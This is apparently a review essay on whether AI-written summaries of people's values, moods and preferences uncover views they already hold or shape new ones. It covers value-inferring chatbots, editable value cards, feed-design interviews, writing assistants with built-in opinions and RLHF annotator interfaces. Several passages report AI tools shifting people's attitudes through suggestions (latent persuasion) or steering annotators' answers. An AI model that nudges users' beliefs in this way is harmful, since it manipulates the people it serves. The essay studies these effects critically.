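*Modifying socially-conscious behavior the foot-in-the-door technique* (Scott, 1977) reports a field experiment on persuading people by first getting them to agree to a small request. Self-perception theory predicts that agreeing will make people see themselves as supporters of the cause. The technique worked, but the experiment provided only modest support for the theory.

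If the theory is right, value summaries should influence people most on questions where their views are unsettled and their past choices point in several directions, and least on the values they know best. An experimenter who tested only obviously false inferences would find little influence and might wrongly conclude that summaries are harmless.

### AI predictions and readings of emotion

People also accept invented claims about themselves when they believe an AI made them. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) gave people fictitious predictions about their own behaviour, supposedly from an AI, astrology or a personality assessment, and they generally found the predictions convincing whatever the source. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reports that positive AI responses made people judge fictitious predictions as more valid, personalized, reliable and useful.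 This matches the older finding that people prefer flattering profiles. But showing that people can't tell true predictions from false ones would also require ratings of predictions with a real basis.

People may accept random readings of their emotions even though they can compare them with how they feel at that moment. In *Dice in the Black Box* (2018), 12 people wrote while a meter displayed random readings of the emotion in their text. Many tested it by typing particular words and watching how it responded. The median rating was still "slightly accurate". One participant had satisfied themselves that the meter was wrong but still described it as having confirmed their expectations. Three others wrote as though it might detect feelings that their words did not express.

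The study had only 12 participants, so it is weak evidence of how common this is. It still shows that people may believe a system's random output even when they can test the system. A changing number can be interpreted in many ways, so someone who expects the meter to work can usually find a sentence that explains its latest movement.

Feedback about emotion can also change behaviour. In *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025), one group saw an analysis of the emotions in messages they had written, and a control group did not. The first group's messages showed stronger negative emotions. The software counted emotional words, so it could label a message negative because of its topic even if the writer felt calm. The paper suggests that people may have started to express their emotions more directly in response to the feedback, which could happen without any change in how they felt.

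A smartwatch reading may sometimes change the feeling it is meant to measure. *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025) studied smartwatch users whose data contradicted how they felt. Users who were certain about their feelings trusted themselves over the watch, but data suggesting a worse state sometimes worried them. Some felt better after seeing more positive data, while a few felt that their negative emotions had been dismissed. The sample was small. Even so, a false reading of stress could become partly true by making someone anxious, and asking her afterwards whether it was accurate would not reveal that the reading had caused her anxiety.

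### AI-written profiles without a false one for comparison

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives some people their own AI-written value profile and others a random profile or a stranger's. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether people change their self-descriptions because the profile is accurate or because it looks like an expert assessment.

*Value Faces* used software to build a separate profile for each of a person's relationships from some of their conversations, then used the profiles to identify which relationship other conversations came from. The software was right 36.8 per cent of the time, compared with 23.0 per cent by chance, so the profiles did not fit every relationship equally well. The 18 participants completed their questionnaires before seeing the results, when the profiles could not yet influence their answers. Some reconsidered their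 self-assessments afterwards, but everyone saw their own profiles, so the study can't show how a false profile would have affected them.

In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants rated answers from several AI personas, including one meant to represent them and a contrasting "Anti-User". Some rated both highly because each captured a different part of their outlook. This suggests that people can see themselves in opposing descriptions, at least on some questions. But a high rating shows that someone accepts an answer, not that reading it changed what they value.

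The communication profiles that Shang and colleagues tested provide better evidence of change. Participants agreed with the AI's rating of a trait in 141 of 411 reviews and defended their own in 142. They adopted the AI's score in 31 and settled on something between the two in 42. The remaining 55 had no clear outcome. People moved toward the AI's rating in about a third of the clear disagreements. The researchers coded these outcomes from people's comments and call the counts approximate.

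Participants sometimes agreed with scores that had no evidence behind them. When the software found no examples of a trait, it assigned a default score that assumed the person did not show it. For angriness, the default was strong disagreement with the statement "I tend to snap at people when I get annoyed." One participant called the result "very reflective of me", but anyone with no recorded outbursts would have received the same flattering score. Participants may have agreed because the score was accurate, since most people probably seldom snap at colleagues, but their agreement does not show that the software had learned anything about them.

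The excerpts that accompanied other scores gave people better reasons to change their minds. One participant had reported rarely making others laugh, then saw examples of doing so. Another decided that "maybe I'm just a little harsh on myself". Either person may have discovered something true or accepted a pleasant correction. If the researchers had given some participants a colleague's scores without telling them, they could have checked how often those participants moved toward the wrong scores. If that rate were also a third, the accuracy of the AI's scores would explain little of the movement.

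## Chatbots and writing tools that put a person's views into words

Shang and colleagues tested communication profiles that gave people scores to accept or dispute. A chatbot can instead use what someone has told it to describe what she cares about in full sentences. She then has to judge wording that is partly her own, which makes it harder to tell how much of the statement came from her.

### A month of chat, then a two-hour interview

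For *AI and My Values*, 20 people texted a chatbot called Day for about a month. Day had instructions to act as a good friend, which did not mention values. People sent an average of 159 messages each, about work, dinner plans, video games and burnout. They also completed a standard questionnaire with three items for each of 19 values. They rated items such as "It is important to them to care for nature" from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Another AI model then read each person's chats and answered the same 57 items as if it were that person.

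Participants completed the questionnaire before seeing any of the AI's inferences, so these could not have influenced their answers. The AI's scores for the 19 values had a rank correlation of about 0.58 with participants' own scores. The AI gave the same answer as the participant 30 per cent of the time and came within one point 64 per cent of the time. If both sets of answers were random and evenly spread over the scale, these figures would be 17 and 44 per cent.

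Part of the 0.58 correlation may come from values people share. If nearly everyone rates being a dependable friend above controlling other people, an AI that gave all 20 participants the same ranking would match each of them fairly well. Comparing each AI profile with a different participant's questionnaire would show how much of the correlation is specific to the individual.

On independent thinking, the AI came within a point of people's answers 75 per cent of the time, but its weighted kappa was only 0.01. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement, and it can be low when nearly everyone gives similar answers. On humility, the AI came within a point only 59 per cent of the time, but its kappa of 0.48 was the highest for any value. The AI was probably better at telling humble people from less humble ones than at telling who prized independent thinking,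 even though its answers on independent thinking were more often within a point. It also tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition.

The researchers then interviewed each participant for about two hours. In one part, participants rated how much AI-written answers to five questions sounded like them, without knowing how the AI had produced each answer. Two questions, on wealth and on community, were the same for everyone. Each participant had written the other three as questions they would ask a possible friend. The table shows average ratings out of 6.

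| What the AI worked from | Wealth | Community | Own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The person's questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random value scores | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Views opposite to the person's | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

The answers based on random scores work much like a sham summary. The AI wrote both these and the questionnaire-based answers from only a list of value scores, so the gap of about one point between their ratings probably reflects the values themselves. People could therefore recognise something of their own outlook. But the random answers still scored above 3 ("a little like me"). Some participants found them pleasant or general enough to fit any set of values, as people often do with generic personality descriptions. The answers based on chats also copied people's tone, which may have raised their ratings.

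### Choosing between two charts

Participants also compared a chart of their questionnaire scores with a chart of the scores the AI had inferred, without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 said the questionnaire chart represented their values better, and five chose the AI's.

This preference does not prove that the questionnaire was more accurate. Its chart summarized 57 answers that participants had given, so they may have chosen it because they recognised those answers, as people in the MIT study may have recognised levels they had accepted. Other participants chose the AI's chart even though the questionnaire's chart reported their own answers.

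Some of them explained why. One woman discovered she had misread several items about leadership. Another thought that Koreans tend to choose the middle of a scale and said she might give more opinionated answers next time, as the AI had. A third participant preferred the AI's scores on items where his own answer would have depended on the situation. People who preferred the questionnaire often said the chatbot had seen only a small part of their lives.

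### What people rejected and what they accepted

After making their choice, participants could read the AI's reasoning for each answer. One man had rated the importance of being wealthy at 5, but the AI gave him a 2, partly because he had enjoyed a cheap kebab. He called the connection forced. Another man had given himself a 2 for wanting power over other people. The AI gave him a 5 because he liked to provoke reactions from the chatbot, but he said he did this out of curiosity.

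The AI also gave one woman a 6 for wanting to avoid being shamed, because she had described herself as embarrassed to exist. She had rated herself 3 and said she didn't care much what other people thought of her. The researchers concluded that the AI had confused private shame with concern for public image.

People often objected to how strongly the AI had stated a value. One said, "it's a good try, but 6 is not the number I'd give." A prompt that only let people affirm or remove a value would not let them record that objection.

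The AI sometimes gave values low scores because people hadn't mentioned them. One man, for example, had rated living in a secure and stable country at 5, but the AI gave him a 2. When he read this, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." The researchers regard his response as automation bias, a tendency to defer to a computer's output. Few people discuss national security with a friend who asks about their day, so his not mentioning it is weak evidence of how much he valued it. His agreement may still have been sincere if the question had made him notice how rarely he thought about the subject.

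The AI wrote its explanations in the first person, as though the participant were explaining their own answer, which may have made its reasoning more persuasive. Participants could check the quotations against what they remembered saying, but the value the AI inferred from those quotations could also sound like their own conclusion.

Another participant seems to have learned something when the AI rated her care for nature at 2, after she had rated it at 5. She said that she did care about nature but was doing little to help it, so she could accept the AI's point about her behaviour without changing her view of what she valued.

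### Why the interviews cannot measure a change in values

The researchers asked people about AI before and after the study but apparently did not repeat the values questionnaire. They report that the explanations changed how some people saw themselves and how others understood the items. This evidence comes from what people said in the interviews, so it cannot show how large any change was or how long it lasted.

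Even a second questionnaire would be hard to interpret on its own. The woman who misread the leadership items would probably move toward the AI's scores because she now understood the questions. The woman who stayed near the middle of the scale might move toward them by using more extreme ratings, with no change in what she valued. The man who reconsidered national security might move toward them because the explanation had persuaded him. All three changes would look alike in the scores. A comparison group that had not seen the AI's account would let researchers rule out only the changes that come from answering a second time.

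By the end, 13 of the 20 participants believed that AI can understand human values, and seven believed that AI can have them. Some of the 13 may have held that view beforehand. They had also read detailed explanations before answering, which the researchers acknowledge may have increased acceptance. An explanation can be convincing even when the inference behind it is wrong. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts, and the average age was 23, so other groups might accept more or fewer of the AI's claims.

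### Value cards that people edit and approve

In *AI and My Values*, people judged accounts that they had no part in revising. By contrast, in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), a chatbot interviewed each person, drafted a "value card" stating one value, and let the person edit it until they were satisfied. The researchers wanted to collect values from the public that could guide how AI models respond.

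Five hundred Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation, took part. Each picked one of three difficult requests to an AI: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son would not do his homework, and one from someone asking what weapons the 6 January rioters had used. The interviewer asked what an AI should consider in its reply.

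Many people begin with a rule or a slogan, so the interviewer could ask what good the rule protects, or what the person had paid attention to in a similar choice. If the person could not answer, it could ask for a story from their own life or about someone they admired. It then checked that the things they had mentioned mattered to them as more than a means to something else. A separate prompt turned these things into a card with a title, a short summary and a list of what to pay attention to.

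The list is meant to make a vague word specific. Two people may say they value honesty, but one person's card might list separating facts from speculation, while the other's might list noticing whether her words feel true to her. These details give readers more to disagree with than a sentence such as "You value honesty".

Ninety-seven per cent of participants finished a card, and 89.1 per cent felt that the process represented them well. The researchers also combined everyone's cards into a map of which values participants considered wiser than others in a given situation. They showed people their own value next to one that others had voted wiser and one voted less wise, and 89 per cent thought their own value was placed fairly.

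### What approval of a card can show

These figures show that people seldom disliked the result. Because they could edit the card, their approval is better evidence than a click on a sentence they can't change. As with the MIT inferences, a record of how often people edited it would show how much they had contributed.

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that a card is harder to fake than a slogan, because people learn what to pay attention to by living according to a value. This is reasonable when the details come from the person's own stories, but the chatbot writes the card and can add details the person never gave. In the choice blindness experiments, some people also gave detailed reasons for choices they had never made, so a detailed statement may not reflect a value the person held before the interview.

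The researchers also compared the interviews with two online discussions in which people submitted statements and voted on one another's. People rated the interviews higher on every relevant question about legitimacy, such as whether they trusted the process, so their approval depended on the type of consultation. But the whole procedure differed, so the higher ratings could come from the card, an interviewer's attention, or the chance to explain oneself at length. A closer comparison would give some people a card drafted for someone else who had answered the same request.

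Klingefjord and colleagues also showed people cards from all three requests and asked which ones an AI would be wise to apply to the request they had picked. People chose cards written for that request 38.2 per cent of the time and cards written for the others 38.3 per cent. The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalize to new situations. It could also mean that the cards were so broad that a card about homework suited a question about abortion equally well. The software had selected cards that resembled each person's own value, which would also make them look equally relevant.

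The researchers also checked whether people who began with ideological statements felt less well represented. They found no correlation, which they interpret as a sign that the interview reached something people cared about behind their slogans. But approval was so high overall that it varied little, which would make a correlation hard to detect.

A person can also approve a card that leaves out her main conviction. She might begin with "Abortion is murder" and end with a card about helping someone find older relatives to talk to. She may sincerely value that kind of help and still believe that abortion is murder. Klingefjord and colleagues would reply that the slogan is not a value by their definition, because it expresses a political position and does not describe what she pays attention to when she chooses. That is a defensible way to decide what belongs on a card, but it means her approval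 shows only that the card describes something she values, not what matters most to her about abortion.

The stories used to build the map may also have influenced participants. To learn which values people considered wiser, the researchers had GPT-4 write stories that presented a character's move from one value to another as a gain in wisdom, then asked participants whether the character had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway the vote and that they do not know by how much. Showing a random half of participants the same story with the change reversed would provide an estimate.

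### Suggestions that help people work out what they want

The value-card interview is based on the assumption that people have values they struggle to put into words. In the social media study, Popowski and colleagues explain why people might need suggestions before they can say what they want.

According to this account, people's first description of what they want is incomplete for three reasons. They often think they understand something well until they have to explain it step by step. They plan for the best case, so someone who asks for a feed of "funny posts" pictures jokes she would enjoy and not the cruel or stale ones that would also qualify. They also tend to think in terms of controls they already know, such as topics and keywords.

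Popowski and colleagues designed their interview to help a person describe the feed she wants without reading thousands of posts and revising her description after each one she dislikes. The AI agent first asks what the feed is for, then which topics belong in it, and then which qualities make a post welcome or unwelcome. It suggests directions, gives examples and raises points that the person has not mentioned. Someone who wants news may have to decide whether she prefers neutral reporting, and someone who wants humour may have to decide how much sarcasm she wants. The person can accept, change or reject the agent's suggestions. The system then uses the resulting written description to select and rank real posts from the social network Bluesky.

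On this view, a suggestion is useful because it gives people something to react to. A person who has never thought about sarcasm in her feed can't say whether she wants it, but when the agent gives an example, she may know at once that she dislikes it. The suggestion has then helped form a preference about the feed, even if that preference draws on a dislike she already had.

The results fit this argument. People who went through the interview rated more posts as wanted, and fewer as unwanted, in the resulting feed than in the feed from their first description. People who only received written instructions and tried again showed no significant improvement. The preference for the new feed was strongest among people whose first descriptions had left out their more specific or unusual wishes, and who therefore had the most to add in the interview.

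Popowski and colleagues also had people judge real posts. A person may approve a description because it sounds sensible, but in a feed she sees actual posts and can like or dislike them. The value-card study had no equivalent test, since participants did not compare replies from an AI that followed their cards with replies from one that did not.

The interview could still have changed what people liked. If the agent persuades someone that sarcasm is a problem, she may reject sarcastic posts that she would have enjoyed the day before. Her new feed would then suit her new taste, and the improvement would look the same as if the agent had uncovered a taste she already had. Whether a preference formed this way can be distorted is a separate question.

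The study's design makes it possible to test for such a change. Random assignment came after the first descriptions, so the feeds built from those descriptions should be equally good on average in both groups. If people who had been through the interview rated these feeds lower after the second stage than the other group did, the interview must have changed their standards.

A new experiment could also vary what the agent asks about. The agent could ask one random group about sarcasm and another about how recent the posts are, and then both groups could rate the same posts. If only the first group rated sarcastic posts lower, the topic of the question would have affected their judgments. The question could be a useful reminder or an unwanted influence, but either way the contents of the feed would depend partly on what the agent happened to ask.

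### Assistants that supply the sentences

Unlike an AI interviewer, which asks questions before drafting anything, a writing assistant can suggest a sentence before someone has decided what she thinks. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) report that Jakesch and colleagues showed in 2023 that suggestions from a language model with a built-in opinion can shift people's attitudes on social issues. They describe this as latent persuasion. People may be less likely to examine the opinion than they would an argument, because they receive it as help with their writing.

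People may accept an assistant's suggestions to save time and effort, so the finished text may not express their own view. A controlled test therefore needs to survey them separately after they write, without the assistant, and compare them with a group that wrote without it. A third group could use an assistant that suggests the opposite opinion, to show whether attitudes follow the suggestions or shift just from writing about the subject.

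In an invented example, 70 per cent of people who write with an assistant that favours a four-day working week produce an essay in favour, compared with 50 per cent of people who write alone. In a survey afterwards, 55 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second support the policy. The assistant has raised support by 20 points in the essays but by only 5 points in the survey. A system that used the essays to infer people's views would overstate the first group's support by 15 points.

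Gao and colleagues tested whether people rely less on an AI assistant after being told it has values of its own. They asked 149 people, about half in India and half in the United States, to write two short texts on subjects such as a favourite food or holiday, with suggestions from the AI. Some first saw a bar chart of the AI's supposed values, some saw those values next to their own, and a baseline group saw neither.

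Seeing the AI's values reduced the share of the final text that came from the AI by an average of 20 per cent. This happened among both Indian and American participants, although the Indian participants relied on the AI more overall. People who saw only the AI's values also wrote more distinctive texts than the baseline group. Those who saw the AI's values compared with their own did not, though the researchers had expected the comparison to work better.

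The researchers made the chart by asking GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. When they later checked the suggestions people received, most were neutral toward the values on the chart, so the chart was not an accurate warning about those suggestions. People therefore seem to have become more cautious about the assistant in general, and did not just filter out suggestions that expressed those values. A general warning could lead them to reject useful suggestions as well as biased ones.

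Lower reliance also does not prove that a warning protects people's opinions. Someone can delete a suggested sentence and make the same point in her own words. The measure would count the new sentence as hers, although the assistant may have given her the idea. Gao and colleagues cite earlier research in which telling people about a bias reduced its influence, but they caution that language models are a more complicated case because the models express values inconsistently.

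Participants answered questions about their own values only once, so the study can't measure change in any individual. One group of 39 people answered after seeing the AI's values and writing both texts, while the other 110 answered before doing either. If assignment to the groups was random, an analyst could check whether the 39 gave answers closer to the AI's than the 110 did.

With groups of that size, the test would reliably detect only a fairly large shift, of about half a standard deviation. It also couldn't separate the effect of the chart from that of writing with the assistant. Still, it would compare people's reports with and without exposure to an AI's values, which the main results do not.

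### Who writes first and who can edit

The four tools differ in how much a person says before the system suggests wording, and in what the person can do with that wording afterwards.

| Study | Who writes first | Who can edit | Views measured without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI and My Values* | The person, in casual chat | Nobody; the person only judges the AI's account | Yes, once, before any feedback |
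| Klingefjord and colleagues | The person, in answers to an interviewer | The person, until satisfied with the card | No; the comparison groups used a different tool |
| Popowski and colleagues | The person, in a full description of the feed | The person, by answering the agent's questions | Yes, in a first description and in a group with no interviewer |
| Gao and colleagues | Either the person or the AI, sentence by sentence | The person, throughout | Own values only, and before any exposure for three of the four groups |

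When people write down their views before using a tool, researchers have a record that the tool has not influenced. Popowski and colleagues could compare each person's new feed with one built from her earlier words to see whether the interview had produced a better feed. The questionnaire in *AI and My Values* could serve the same purpose if people answered it again. A writing assistant that suggests words from the first sentence leaves no such record. An experimenter could create one by asking for a one-line opinion before turning the suggestions on, though people might then stick to that opinion to be consistent.

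Being able to edit a text lets people correct mistakes, but it may also make the parts they don't change feel like their own. A woman who changes two words on her value card may then feel responsible for the other forty. If she later describes herself in the same terms, the card may have captured what she already believed, or she may be repeating a statement she helped write. None of these studies asked people to describe their values again, in their own words, some weeks after they stopped using the tool.

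## Showing annotators the numbers a preference model assumes

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used a driving game to test whether an interface can change people's answers without changing their goal. The game's rules set how many points everything is worth, so people's answers can be checked against a known list of values. No such list exists for checking whether a value card matches what its owner really values.

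In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a system's outputs and pick the better one. Software uses their choices to estimate a reward function, a rule that assigns points to whatever the system does. Developers then train the system to earn as many points as it can.

To infer points from choices, the software needs a preference model, which is an assumption about how people turn points into choices. If the assumption is wrong, the software can learn the wrong reward function even from honest answers. The usual remedy is a better model, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get the annotators (the people who make the comparisons) to answer the way the model assumes.

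### Two ways to judge a path

In the game, a delivery van moves around a grid. Each move on ordinary road subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1, and reaching the goal adds 50 and ends the game. Hitting a sheep subtracts 50 and also ends the game. Annotators see two short paths, usually of three moves each, and pick one.

*Partial return* is the sum of the points along a path. *Regret* is the number of points a path gives up compared with the best possible driving:

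regret = best possible total from the start − (points on the path + best possible points afterwards)

Suppose the van starts six moves from the goal. Each of the first five moves loses a point and the sixth earns 50, so the best possible total is 45. One path goes three moves toward the goal, and another goes three moves away from it and ends on a coin.

| Path | Partial return | Best possible points afterwards | Total | Regret |
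|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the goal, no coin | −3 | 48 | 45 | 0 |
| Away from the goal, one coin | −2 | 42 | 40 | 5 |

Both models use σ, the same function as the MIT study's choice model, to convert the difference between two paths into a probability. With these numbers, the partial return model gives a 73 per cent chance that someone picks the path with the coin, while the regret model gives a 99 per cent chance that they pick the path toward the goal.

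If she does pick the path toward the goal, software that assumes partial return will wrongly estimate that coins are bad, because the points on the two paths differ only by the coin.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had already found in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that regret predicts people's choices better than partial return does. In their example, one car is speeding toward a brick wall and another escapes the wall with a scrape. The scrape loses points and the crash has not happened yet, so partial return is higher for the car that is about to crash. They also suspected that people can judge either by outcomes or by the quality of decisions, and that training or the interface could influence which standard they use.

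### Displaying, teaching and rewording

The new experiments tested that suspicion in three ways. In each, the researchers first taught people how the game was scored, and later excluded anyone who did badly on a comprehension survey or preferred a path that hit a sheep to one that did not.

In the display experiment, one group saw each path's score, another saw its regret, labelled "opportunity cost", and a control group saw only the paths. Everyone answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?" Nobody told people to use the numbers, but the numbers influenced their answers, just as displayed predictions influenced film ratings.

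In the training experiment, people learned to calculate one of the two quantities, then practised using it to choose and were told whether each choice was correct. In another experiment, people received the same training and then played a new game, in which a spaceship travels to Earth and the points are different.

The third intervention changed only the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage regret.

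The table shows how often people picked the path that the target model ranks higher. Software then learned reward functions from each group's answers, and the last column compares how often those functions led a simulated van to drive almost as well as possible.

| Intervention | Target model | People (target group / control) | Match, control | Match, target group | Learned reward function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
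| Display | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Display | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Rewording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
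| Rewording | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |

The display had a large effect, but the groups did not judge the same mix of paths. Pairs in which only one path reached an end point, many of them easy, made up 46 and 41 per cent of the questions for the two groups that saw numbers, and 21 per cent for the control group. Even if everyone had answered all of these pairs as the models predict, the difference in mix would have raised the match to only about 65 per cent for partial return and 67 per cent for regret. The display probably accounts for much of the rest of the increase.

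The training and rewording experiments avoided this problem by giving every group the same 500 pairs, but each group's answers came from only nine or ten people. The statistical tests treat the answers as independent, but one person's 50 answers are likely to resemble one another, so the results are less certain than the tests suggest.

Exclusions may also have made the trained groups less comparable. The researchers removed 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Regret training may have helped people understand the game, or that group may have had more attentive people by chance.

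Training in partial return carried over to the spaceship game, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. The regret group found it harder to focus than the partial return group, but rated the difficulty at only 2.4 on a scale from 1 ("very easy") to 7 ("very difficult"). A simpler explanation is that regret training had little room to improve results, since the control group already matched the regret model 73 per cent of the time.

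Rewording had the smallest effect, and only the question about immediate outcomes reliably changed people's answers. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to credit a path for luck as well as for good decisions. The question instead moved answers significantly toward regret, which ignores luck. Even the people who design a question may not predict how it will change the answers.

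### Better answers and better reward functions

More conformity did not always produce a better reward function. People trained in partial return followed it closely, but the software learned less from their answers than the regret results suggested it would. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of pairs in which one path ended early. Without enough of these pairs, a partial return model can't be used to determine whether each move loses or earns a point, because adding the same amount to every move doesn't change comparisons between paths of equal length. The learned reward functions improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one path ended early.

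In two of the regret experiments, by contrast, the reward function improved even though people's answers matched the model no more often than the control group's. The researchers judged these improvements by comparing curves and did not test them statistically, so they could be due to chance. People may also have matched the model on different pairs than the control group did, and some pairs give more information about the points than others.

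### Changing an answer without changing the goal

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they do not try to alter a person's reward function, only how the person uses it to generate preferences. An answer depends on both:

answer = rule for judging paths, applied to the goal

The goal of the game is to score points, and the researchers set the point values. If a trained annotator switches from the direct path to the one with the coin, she may be applying a different rule to the same point values rather than valuing coins more. Software without access to the rule or the point values could not distinguish these explanations. If coins could be collected only once, the switch would also be consistent with her still using the regret rule but valuing a coin at more than 6 points.

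The people trained in partial return provide some evidence for the researchers' claim. When asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better, they averaged 4.2 out of 7, where 7 meant "always". People trained in regret averaged 6.3 when asked about their own rule. The partial return group therefore followed a rule that many of them did not fully accept, which suggests that their answers had changed more than their idea of good driving.

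The researchers also considered whether the interventions had simply taught people the points more thoroughly. They argue that one group's answers would then have fitted both models best. In the main experiments, each group's answers instead fitted its own target model best. Better understanding therefore can't be the whole explanation, but it may be part of it, because the answers of people trained in regret also fitted the partial return model better than the control group's did.

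The training result is less surprising given the wording of the final question. The partial return group answered "which path has the highest score so far?", while the control group said which path they preferred. Anyone who can add up the points can answer the first question correctly, whatever they want the van to do. Their answer is therefore not a preference in the ordinary sense, though their goal may well be unchanged. The display experiment is a better test of influence on a judgment because everyone answered the same question.

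None of the experiments measured participants' goals after the intervention. The comprehension survey tested knowledge of the rules, such as what happens when the van hits a sheep, but someone can know the rules without caring about the score. Letting participants drive the van after making their comparisons would have been a more direct check. If those trained in partial return still headed for the destination, they would have kept the same goal and changed only how they answered.

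People also had little reason to revise a goal they had adopted only for a short paid task. A woman whose religious upbringing conflicts with her family loyalties may be less sure of her goal, and the same display could influence that goal as well as her answer.

### When nobody supplies the goal

Much of the feedback that developers collect isn't based on a fixed set of points. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset for which 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India compared AI responses. They were told to follow their own opinions and not an external rubric. If a new interface changed answers like these, researchers would have no list of points to check whether it had changed people's opinions or only how they expressed them.

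The researchers' claim could still hold for some personal values. Suppose a woman has long cared about her family's customs but is indifferent to religious ritual. Asked how much she values "tradition", she answers 3 out of 7 because she takes the word to mean religion. If the system explains that the word means family customs, she answers 6, even though her values have not changed.

Annotators face the same ambiguity with ordinary words. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each may answer consistently, so asking them again would not reveal that they are judging different things. An interface that gives everyone the same definition would change some answers by changing how people read the question.

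The claim is harder to defend for preferences that people construct as they answer, because it assumes that a goal exists first and that the interface affects only what happens next. A person with no settled view of tradition has no such goal beforehand. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people are most likely to construct preferences when questions are unfamiliar or value-laden. They accept that many annotators have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than the other.

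They also found that unstable answers do not simply cancel out. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful reversed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Conclusions about what people value can therefore depend on whose answers researchers treat as preferences. The remaining annotators were not necessarily right, since someone can be consistent about a question she has misunderstood.

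Another difference is that the numbers beside each path in the display experiment were correct, because the researchers calculated them from the real points. A system that tells someone how much she values privacy has only an estimate. If she relies on it as annotators relied on the displayed scores, she will repeat its errors.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that developers could use their method to collect some comparisons based on outcomes and others based on decisions, instead of choosing a single way of answering. The two can differ, since winning the lottery is better than losing it, but buying a ticket is still a poor decision. For personal values, a system could ask a man which holiday he would rather have had and, separately, which he thinks he was right to choose. He could answer the beach to the first question and his parents' house to the second without contradicting himself,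 and a summary that combined both answers into one score for tradition would lose the difference.

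## Methods for separating discovery from agreement with a suggestion

There is no list of points for a person's values as there is for the driving game, so experimenters have to learn what a summary does by showing different people different things. In an invented example, a company asks 500 users to rate how much they value tradition, shows each one the inference "You value tradition", and asks again a month later. The average rises from 4.6 to 5.2 out of 7. The summary may have reminded people of something true, led them to believe something false, or had no effect.

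### Comparing with people who see nothing

A no-feedback condition rules out changes that would have happened without the summary. For example, users might rate tradition higher in December than in November, or read the question more carefully the second time.

People also give different answers to the same question for no obvious reason. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six cases appeared in every session, with the layout shuffled. In the larger of two studies, with 52 people, participants departed from their usual answer less than 1 per cent of the time on easy cases and 12 to 14 per cent of the time on controversial ones. In the smaller study, with 19 people, they did so 5 to 10 per cent of the time on the harder cases.

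*Moral Change or Noise?* repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. They changed their answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when a case involved more trade-offs. Nobody in either project received feedback about their values.

Comparing one answer before a summary with one answer after it will show even more change than this, because either answer could be the unusual one. If answers vary independently between sessions, the average and spread in the larger Boerstler study imply that two answers to the same controversial case would differ about 20 per cent of the time. So if 26 per cent of people change their answer after reading a summary, the summary may account for only 6 of those percentage points.

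Carelessness doesn't explain all of this variation. Boerstler and colleagues found that people took longer over their unusual answers to the controversial cases and were least consistent when the two patients were nearly equal by the participants' own standards. People who are torn in this way may also be the easiest for a summary to influence.

### Measuring before the summary

Asking people to rate their values before they see a summary shows whose ratings changed and by how much. It also makes the experiment more precise, because analysts can adjust for people's initial differences. If people's first and second ratings correlate at 0.7, the adjustment roughly halves the number of participants needed.

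An early rating can also affect the later one, since people may repeat their first answer to be consistent. An experimenter can check for this by asking only a random half of each group for the early rating. If the summary has a smaller effect in that half, the early rating probably made people harder to influence.

### Selection that looks like change

Comparing the before and after ratings of people who affirmed an inference with those of people who removed it can make it look as though people changed when nobody did.

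Suppose 200 people all rate tradition at 5 today, but half of them usually rate it 4 and half usually rate it 6. Everyone reads "You value tradition". Of the 100 people who usually rate it 6, 80 affirm the statement, compared with 30 of the 100 who usually rate it 4. A week later, everyone gives their usual rating.

| Response | People who usually say 4 | People who usually say 6 | First average | Second average |
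|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmed | 30 | 80 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Removed | 70 | 20 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Everyone | 100 | 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Whether people affirmed or removed the inference only revealed differences that the first rating had missed. This makes it appear that people who affirmed it moved toward it and people who removed it moved away.

In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, Chen and Risen identified this problem in the older experiments, where people ranked or rated items, chose between two of them, and then judged them all again.

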